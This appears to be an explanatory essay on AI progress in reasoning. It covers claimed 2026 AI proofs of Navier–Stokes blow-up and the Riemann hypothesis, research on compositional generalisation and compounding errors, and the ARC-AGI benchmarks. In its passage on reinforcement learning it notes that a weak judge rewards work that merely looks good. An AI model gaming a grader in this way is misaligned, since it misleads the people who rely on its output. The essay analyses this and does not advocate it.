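$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (which smooths the motion out) and f an outside force. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, is to determine whether smooth motion can "blow up", with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that it can. In their proof, a fluid starts at rest under a smooth force and forms a vortex that spirals inward as it stretches and speeds up. The terms in the equation grow without bound but cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

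OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how this happened. The system used a new general-purpose internal model, still in training and stronger than GPT-6 Astra, which could search a stored copy of the internet and run code. In the successful group, about 10,000 copies of the model worked at once, exchanging messages, and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents were launched. The paper reports using Lean only afterwards, when GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating the finished proof and checking it. One new proof doesn't refute Marcus's 2022 prediction about translating any proof in the literature, but the prediction looks unlikely to hold until 2029.

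OpenAI's staff chose the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They gave groups of agents different versions of the question, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents then settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff gave that result to the Navier–Stokes groups, moved agents from other problems, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass useful findings between groups. These were management decisions, and OpenAI mentions no mathematical idea that came from its staff.

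People outside the company may have contributed more. Willison (2026) explains in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work before it was published, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from it helped to improve the models. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force.

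The search also cost "millions of dollars", according to OpenAI executives cited in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, which would cost roughly $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra that Willison uses. Ten thousand agents trying things at random would never have found the vortex, even with that much searching.

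### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof about pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The new proof shows that it is, which settles half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero.

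The human contribution to the proof was mostly earlier mathematics. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the work the proof rests on. The computer check may lend some support to Marcus's view, but checking a finished proof doesn't show what it took to find the argument.

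### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, years before most forecasters expected one. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and those zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It is equivalent to a bound on the error in a simple estimate:

$$\left|\,\pi(x) - \int_2^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}\,\right| \;\le\; C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

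where π(x) is the number of primes up to x and C is a constant. Roughly speaking, the integral gets the first half of the digits of π(x) right.

Alpöge worked with Anthropic's Claude and contributed far more than OpenAI's staff had on Navier–Stokes. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account in the blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. For example, the argument needed a chain of theta lifts (each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another), and Claude suggested making the chain about √X steps long for a sum over X terms. According to Quanta Magazine, this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. By contrast, Torres (2026)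 reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, 17 million lines of it. The sketch in his note made no sense to experts, one of whom told Quanta that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where specialists had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib, which guards against proving a subtly different claim. Several separate proof checkers, written in different programming languages,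 accepted the proof, and two of them have themselves been proved unable to accept a false one. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026), who ran his checks with Claude Code, adds that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Marcus says the proof relied heavily on Lean and Mathlib. The checking clearly did, but it is less clear that the discovery did, because Alpöge describes the formalisation as something he and Claude "also" did. Marcus has a stronger case about Mathlib, whose two million lines of formal mathematics took hundreds of people years to write. He also complains that the proof runs to 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge has since said this figure was a joke and the real length is about 60,000 pages.

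An expert guide may not always be necessary. Abramov (2026), a self-described "math noob", recounts in *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* how he spent a month of free time working with a frontier model and Lean. He believes he has a Lean proof of a 50-year-old conjecture about omnific integers, a number system that includes infinite whole numbers. The conjecture says that whenever ab = cd, there are e, f, g and h with a = ef, b = gh, c = eg and d = fh. This is easy for ordinary numbers. For example, with 6 × 10 = 4 × 15, the four factors are 2, 3, 2 and 5. The proof has passed automated checks, but mathematicians have not independently verified it. Abramov needed Lean more than Alpöge did, since he couldn't have judged the argument himself.

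### Whether a tool counts as a reasoning component

Marcus sees this record as support for his view. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he argued that a model that writes and runs Python is already a hybrid, because the interpreter follows explicit rules. On that reading, the companies adopted his idea while publicly describing their work as scaling.

The opposing reading is that the tools are ordinary and the change was in the model. Mathematicians had Python and Lean for years without using them to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A model that has learned to write programs will naturally use them, and Todd listed tool use as part of what scaling now includes. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, titled his post about the proof *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, a joke about critics who said that language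 models only repeat patterns.

The disagreement is partly about what "neurosymbolic" means. The term can cover both AlphaGeometry, whose symbolic engine made every deduction, and a chatbot with a calculator. In this broad sense, the claim that AGI needs neurosymbolic methods is hard to disprove, but it gives no reason to expect AGI late, because chatbots can already use calculators. A narrower claim, that developers must build explicit rules into the reasoning itself, could imply a considerable delay. The 2025 Olympiad results count against this narrower claim, and so does the Navier–Stokes work, unless the code its agents ran made undisclosed use of Lean or something similar.

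An experiment could test the narrow claim against its rival. Researchers would give a model the same new problems and number of tokens under three conditions: no tools, code only, and code with Lean. They would repeat this with each new generation of models. If Marcus is right, the scores without tools should level off while the others keep climbing, but if scaling is enough, the scores without tools should follow the others upward after a delay. The Olympiad results look like the second pattern, since general models without Lean beat AlphaProof's 2024 result with Lean a year later, but the models and problems were different. A stricter version of the experiment would also remove machine-checked proofs from training, but this would be expensive and companies have little reason to do it.

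Some evidence suggests that models can check arguments without a formal checker. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Those models were reading ordinary mathematical prose. But finding a mistake is easier than certifying that there is none, and nobody would have accepted 17 million lines based only on a chatbot's assessment.

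### Why checkable answers make training easier

Marcus's better argument is about other fields. He compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 win at chess, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess. The comparison is wrong about the model, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and does freelance jobs. It is somewhat persuasive about the method, because success in chess and formal mathematics can be tested easily and exactly, unlike success in most work.

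The importance of that test is visible in how reinforcement learning works. A model π with parameters θ is given a problem x and writes an attempt y, which receives a reward R, say 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise. In a basic form of the method, training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where b is the average reward. Attempts that beat the average become more likely and the rest become less likely. Lean can supply R for millions of attempts at almost no cost, and it is practically never wrong. For a building design or a business plan, someone has to judge each attempt, and a poor judge trains the model to produce work that merely looks good. The AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, for example, passed nearly three times as many of one model's projects as people did. Training with that judge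 would have given at least 65% of the rewards to work that people rejected.

Models also improve at tasks without perfect checkers, though more slowly than on FrontierMath's hardest tier, where scores went from about 5% to saturation in fourteen months. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad work, stressed that the model had improved at writing proofs several pages long in ordinary language, even though these are hard to grade automatically. Models have also improved quickly at the index's freelance projects, although people judge every one.

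Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, imagines a world where AI solves the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. Given that possibility, a forecaster whose milestone is competence at nearly all cognitive work shouldn't bring her date forward by as much as the theorems alone would suggest. Yudkowsky draws a more alarming conclusion from the same premise. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Some AI research has such a test, since a program can measure within hours whether a new training method lowers the loss of a small model. But there is no such test for deciding which questions deserve a month of a laboratory's computing power, and human researchers may remain necessary longest for those decisions.

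## Experiments on whether language models can combine known steps

A 17-million-line proof combines an enormous number of smaller steps, but experiments on much simpler tasks, some of them done before ChatGPT, cast doubt on whether language models can combine what they know. A person who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean also understands "jump twice", even if she has never heard the words together. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack it and so can't be good models of the mind. If language models lack it too, AGI may need a different design, because most unfamiliar problems are new combinations of familiar parts.

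### SCAN

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the idea into a test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times over. They trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. A recurrent network is an older design that reads words one at a time and keeps a running summary. They tried 180 versions of the network, and the table gives the best result on each test.

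| What was new in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.8% |
| Longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the network had trained on every combination of "walk", "run" and "look", but had seen "jump" only by itself. "Turn left" was easier because the network had also seen left turns in many other commands, such as "walk left". Adding eight combinations with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The networks could therefore learn to combine words, but they needed dozens of examples where a person needs none. They also made strange mistakes. For example, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

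The "jump" test is a little unfair, as Lake and Baroni partly admit. A network that has seen "jump" only in isolation has no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, whereas people already know this. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, found that networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reverse task, which is to turn actions back into commands.

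Language models are trained on a great deal of text about jumping and walking, and by 2022 they could solve SCAN. That year, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google reported in *Least-to-Most Prompting* that an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 generation solved at least 99% of the longer-sequence test when given only 14 examples and a prompt that made it break each command into parts first.

### A network trained to generalise

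Lake and Baroni later showed that a standard network could learn the skill of combining known steps. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a transformer, the design behind today's language models, on a long series of small tasks. Each task had its own randomly generated grammar, so memorising word meanings from earlier tasks didn't help. The network had to work out the meanings from a few examples and then combine them.

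Lake and Baroni compared their network with 25 people, who studied 14 instructions in an invented language and then tried ten new ones. The people gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. The people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8% on answers longer than any in the examples. The close match is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni had deliberately mixed human-style mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them. When their best network always gave its most likely answer, it got everything right.

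The same method brought the error rate below 1% on SCAN's "jump" test and on a similar benchmark called COGS. Those results cover new words and new word combinations, but not new sentence structures. The model was an ordinary transformer with no symbolic parts, and only its training tasks were unusual. By 2023, then, a network could pass the "jump" test without the built-in rules that some might have thought necessary in 2017.

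### Multiplication and logic puzzles

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The paper describes each problem as a graph of intermediate results, such as the product of two digits or a carry, and finds that accuracy fell towards zero as the graphs grew. The same happened with logic puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and with which pet.

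To give the models a better chance, the team trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed all the working.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations they had seen before. Some digits of a product are easy to get without doing the whole calculation. For example, 739 × 284 must end in 6 because 9 × 4 = 36, and it probably starts with 2 because 700 × 300 = 210,000. The middle digits of the answer, 209,876, depend on all the carrying. In one set of four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written working, so the model can't have got those answers just by following its working.

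In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested multiplication again, on Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1, as part of a study with 200,000 prompts. Accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer, but they attribute this to small errors in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token counts. In their account, the model gives a little attention to the wrong digits in a long row of similar ones, and these errors add up.

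Raju and Netrapalli tested this by prompting the model to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 7,869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9 and every digit was labeled with its place. With this prompt, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. Labels shouldn't help so much if the model simply can't combine steps. However, one result fits the older explanation better. Pro's mistakes in plain addition followed no regular pattern until the prompt made it use a particular method, and the researchers suspect it had been switching methods depending on the length of the numbers.

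### Changed numbers and irrelevant sentences

School word problems test whether a model can select the right steps as well as carry them out. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, took problems from a popular benchmark and generated new versions with different names and numbers. The required steps stayed the same, so a model that worked through them should have scored about the same every time. Scores varied between versions and were usually lower than on the original problems, which suggests that the models had partly memorised the benchmark.

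Adding an irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65%. In one example, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The total is 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, presumably because "but five of them" usually comes before a subtraction in such problems.

These models are now obsolete, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, already lost less accuracy than the others. The theorems of 2026 clearly show that models can do the arithmetic. They are weaker evidence that models can ignore irrelevant facts, because well-posed mathematical questions, unlike most emails from clients, seldom contain any.

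### How errors compound

Dziri and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect failure on long problems, and LeCun has made much the same argument. If each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, the probability that all n steps succeed is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each step has an independent error probability of e = 0.01, the chance of getting every step right is about 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that critics have used this calculation to predict a hard limit on what language models can do.

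Even if the formula is right, it partly supports the optimists. A model with an error rate of e per step has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) steps, which is 69 for e = 0.01 and 693 for e = 0.001. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps but lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Forecasts based on time horizons, the length of task an AI can complete, depend on gains of this kind.

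The formula also assumes that a mistake is permanent. Suppose instead that a model whose work contains a mistake finds and repairs it with probability c at each later step. The probability s that its work is correct after n steps is then

$$s_n = (1-e)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}), \qquad s_n \to \frac{c}{c+e}$$

For e = 0.01 and c = 0.2, the chance of success levels off at about 95%, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If c is zero, the old formula applies and success becomes less likely with each added step. Dziri and colleagues included c in their proof in *Faith and Fate*, but they assumed it was tiny because they counted only accidents in which a wrong input happens to produce the right output. A reasoning model that rereads its working and tries again has a much better way to recover.

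*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot* (2026) reports that language models reliably fix a mistake when the prompt attributes it to someone else but miss the same mistake in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models mostly had the knowledge they needed but failed to use it.

Reviewing its own answers can also make a model less accurate. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes rounds of review with the same equation, where e is now the chance of making a right answer wrong and c the chance of fixing a wrong one. If both are 5%, accuracy drifts towards 50%, so a model that started at 80% would get worse with each round.

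Errors are also not independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that they concentrate on a few key tokens, while the context almost completely determines the rest, which would make long outputs more reliable than the formula suggests. But Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in the context, which would make long outputs less reliable. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before each answer reduced it.

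### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution is to move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the others on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2^N − 1.

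*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models were ahead at medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on hard puzzles. On Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which they failed, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The Apple team suggested that the approach might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

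Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment mostly written by Claude Opus, raised several objections. One was that the answer was too long for the models' output limits. The third column below is based on Lawsen's estimate of about ten tokens per move. The last column shows how often a solution would be free of errors if each move were independently right 99.5% of the time.

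| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list the moves | Error-free solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically none |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically none |

The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, which is too few for the 13-disk solution. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple have since removed the results for more than 12 disks. But the eight-disk solution needs only 4% of the limit, and Lawsen concedes that the failures start well before the limit. He suggests that the models chose to stop, since one of them wrote that it would do so "to avoid making this too long". The Apple team replies in its revised paper that the first wrong move with eight disks comes at around move 40 of 255. A model that stopped on purpose would leave a short list of correct moves, so the Apple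 team's argument is stronger on this point.

Lawsen was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows that N pairs can cross in a boat that holds k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, but the Apple team had used one with six or more pairs and marked the models wrong for failing.

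The revised paper leaves those cases out, but most of the models already fail with three pairs, which take 11 crossings to solve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this puzzle even though it could solve a 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time. These failures are better evidence for the sceptics than the Hanoi results, because errors have little chance to compound over 11 steps. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web.

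The last objection was about code. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the request to a student asking to use software in an integration exam. They are right that writing the program doesn't show the model can carry out the 32,767 moves itself. But whether it can hardly matters for a forecast of AGI, since no employer would want a model to write out every move.

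### Whether reasoning collapsed

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple also put the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same point as without it. Raju and Netrapalli did something similar with newer models and also saw accuracy collapse. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that a model that can't follow a given method has a deep problem with logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli argue instead that a model given the method has nothing left to reason about, so its failure must come from accumulated noise.

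Their theory gives a formula for accuracy in terms of the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. If there are two such directions, the formula simplifies to

$$a = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{r c^2}\right)$$

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Independent errors that also gave 63% at length 100 would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Accumulated noise therefore produces a flat stretch followed by a steep drop, which looks much like a sudden loss of ability. The accumulated-noise formula fitted most of the eight tasks well, and the standard formula for independent errors, (1 − e)^n, did not.

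Noise alone can make accuracy collapse as puzzles get harder, so a collapse doesn't show that a model is pattern matching, though it is often read that way. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, on the hypothesis that performance would decline gradually if the models were really reasoning and collapse if they were pattern matching. They found collapses and concluded that the models rely on brittle shortcuts. Plotting Tower of Hanoi results by number of disks also makes any decline look steeper, since each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

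The models' uneven performance is the more useful finding. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved Hanoi at the fourth level of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level but was the best at Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap sides by sliding and jumping. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube. If the results reflected a single general skill at following steps, the models' ranking should have been more consistent across puzzles. These models date from 2025, and it is unclear how far the latest ones have evened out.

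### A million moves without an error

By November 2025, researchers had got language models through a Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how they did it. They gave every move to a separate model call, discarded suspicious-looking answers, and had the calls vote until one answer was ahead by k votes. If there are two candidate answers and each vote is right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability

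$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

For p = 0.99, a lead of three votes would get all the moves right about a third of the time, and a lead of four about 99% of the time, because the extra vote cuts the error rate per move a hundredfold.

Voting fails if a model is usually wrong about a particular step. If the model is right 40% of the time (p = 0.4), the right answer wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes and only 2% when it is ten, so requiring a larger lead makes the result worse. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports steps like this in Checker Jumping, where OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting works so well in Hanoi because o4-mini's error rate there was at most 8% on every move with up to 12 disks.

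Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to have the model predict the next eight moves whenever the votes disagreed. A bad move often leads to trouble a few moves later, so looking ahead can expose the mistake and let the model correct it. With this change, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, which take 195 moves. It had failed beyond 11 pieces per side when each step was handled separately. The hard steps also differed between models, so in a team of different models, some might get right the steps that others get wrong.

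In both studies people had divided the task into steps, and Pushkin and Abbé also supplied the winning strategy, so the results reflect the whole system, not the model alone. They still show that spending more can lower a high error rate over long tasks. Forecasters who thought compounding errors set a hard limit now need to ask which real jobs can be divided into small steps that a model gets right more often than not.

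### What written working makes possible

Theory helps explain why writing out the steps matters so much. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many dependent steps it can do in one pass. If someone shuffles five cups with a long series of swaps, for example, an observer has to account for every swap to know the final order. Under a widely held conjecture about computation, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for arbitrarily long series if it has to answer at once. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can if it writes down its progress, because each token it writes becomes input for the next, so each new step is small.

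More layers also help. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the length of this type of problem. The network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. According to several proofs that Raju and Netrapalli cite, a transformer that can write out unlimited intermediate steps can in principle carry out any computation.

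These results rule out the sceptics' strongest claim, that the transformer architecture makes composition impossible. They do not show whether training will find the right parameters. Pushkin and Abbé cite evidence of a "compositionality gap", in which models do worse on a combined task than their success on the separate parts would predict. Larger models had the gap too.

Whether training succeeds seems to depend heavily on the data. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) summarises research in which increasing model size and data enabled models to generalise to unseen combinations, as long as the training examples covered enough of the possibilities. Other work it cites found that coverage alone is not always enough. The paper notes that most of these studies used tightly controlled settings without reinforcement learning, and it tests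 the effect of adding reinforcement learning, including on skills missing from the training data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) examines which properties of the data matter, such as the order of the parts and whether training covers them all, to predict when a model will handle something new.

Developers can widen the range of tasks a model trains on by generating more of them, much as Lake and Baroni did with their random grammars, so the need for wide training coverage is a weak reason to expect AGI late. That need is a bigger problem if AGI must also handle tasks nobody thought to include in training, such as the unfamiliar puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmark.

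## The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras and worked at Google until 2024, designed the ARC-AGI benchmark to test how well a system copes with tasks it has never practised. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that AI researchers were measuring skill when they should have been measuring how efficiently a system acquires it. A chess program may beat everyone after millions of games against itself, but a person who plays decently after fifty games has learned far more from each one. Chollet's definition of intelligence, much simplified, is

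$$I \;\approx\; \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\,\text{skill}\times\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}\,\right]$$

Priors are what a system knows before it starts practising, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test situations differ from that practice. Training a model on millions more examples may raise its skill without raising its intelligence, because the extra experience also increases the denominator.

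### One puzzle and a program that solves it

Each puzzle in the first version of ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles use no words and require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object or of symmetry. In an easy one from the public set, the input is a 3 × 3 grid and the output is 9 × 9. Here is an input with its solution, where # is a coloured cell:

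```
# . #        # . # . . . # . #
# . #        # . # . . . # . #
# # .        # # . . . . # # .
             # . # . . . # . #
             # . # . . . # . #
             # # . . . . # # .
             # . # # . # . . .
             # . # # . # . . .
             # # . # # . . . .
```

The rule is to replace every coloured cell with a copy of the whole input and every empty cell with an empty block. A short program can do this by enlarging the input threefold, separately laying out nine copies of it in a square, and keeping only the cells that are coloured in both results. All three operations would be useful in many other puzzles.

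A computer could find this program by trying sequences of operations, but the number of sequences grows quickly with their length. A library of 100 operations allows a million three-step sequences and ten billion five-step ones. If a neural network used the grids to choose the five most promising operations at each step, only 3,125 five-step sequences would remain. Chollet thinks AGI needs both program search, which can find an exact rule from two or three examples, and neural networks, which supply the intuition that keeps the search short. In his plan, described in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, the system also saves useful combinations of operations as new operations, so its library grows and later problems take fewer steps.

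### Five years of low scores, then o3

The first ARC contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search over hand-written operations, and this approach dominated for three more years. Language models grew enormously in that time, but their scores hardly improved. By Chollet's account, GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, four years later, scored 5%.

People did much better. *H-ARC* (LeGris et al., 2024) found that the average participant solved 76% of the public training puzzles and 64% of a harder public set. Almost every puzzle was solved by at least one participant.

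In June 2024, while ARC-AGI scores were still low, Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "five to ten years". He said that OpenAI had led the big laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement about language models had drawn people and money away from other ideas. Nobody can test what would have happened otherwise, but his second reason looked weaker within six months, because OpenAI then produced the largest jump in scores in the history of Chollet's benchmark.

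That jump came from o3, an early reasoning model. In December 2024 Chollet announced that it had scored 75.7% within the test's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the tested model on most of the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed. The following April it released a different model as o3, which scored 53% at its medium setting.

Chollet called the result a breakthrough, and since o3 was a reasoning model, it also supported his view that pretraining alone would not be enough. A year later, in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he said that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". In March 2026, the newest models still did poorly on the first version of the puzzles without a reasoning stage, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, founded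 ARC Prize to run the contests.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

The second version, from March 2025, kept the grids but required solvers to combine several rules or apply rules in sequence. People needed about five minutes per puzzle, up from 30 seconds in the first version. The released version of o3 scored under 3%. By the end of 2025 the best verified system had reached 54%, and in December 2026 four contest teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize.

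ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 × 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. A player has to press keys or click on cells to discover how the game works, guess what counts as winning, and then plan. Later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The score of a level depends on the number of actions the AI took, a, and a human baseline, h. For a game with levels numbered l = 1, 2, and so on,

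$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2, \qquad \text{game score} = \frac{\sum_l l\,S_l}{\sum_l l}$$

with S capped slightly above 1, the game score capped according to how many levels the AI finished, and S = 0 for an unfinished level. An AI that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the marks. One that finishes only the first of five levels, using four times the baseline, gets 0.4%. The best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% at launch, so they were very far from human performance, but a score this low could still include finishing the easy first level of every game. The squaring also makes progress look sudden, since doubling a model's efficiency quadruples its score.

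ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means only that each game is solvable by some people. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize tested 414 candidates and used 135. The baseline for each level comes only from players who completed it.

### The dispute over memory between moves

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that shows the model each frame and passes on its moves. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest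 messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% while using a sixth as much output, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

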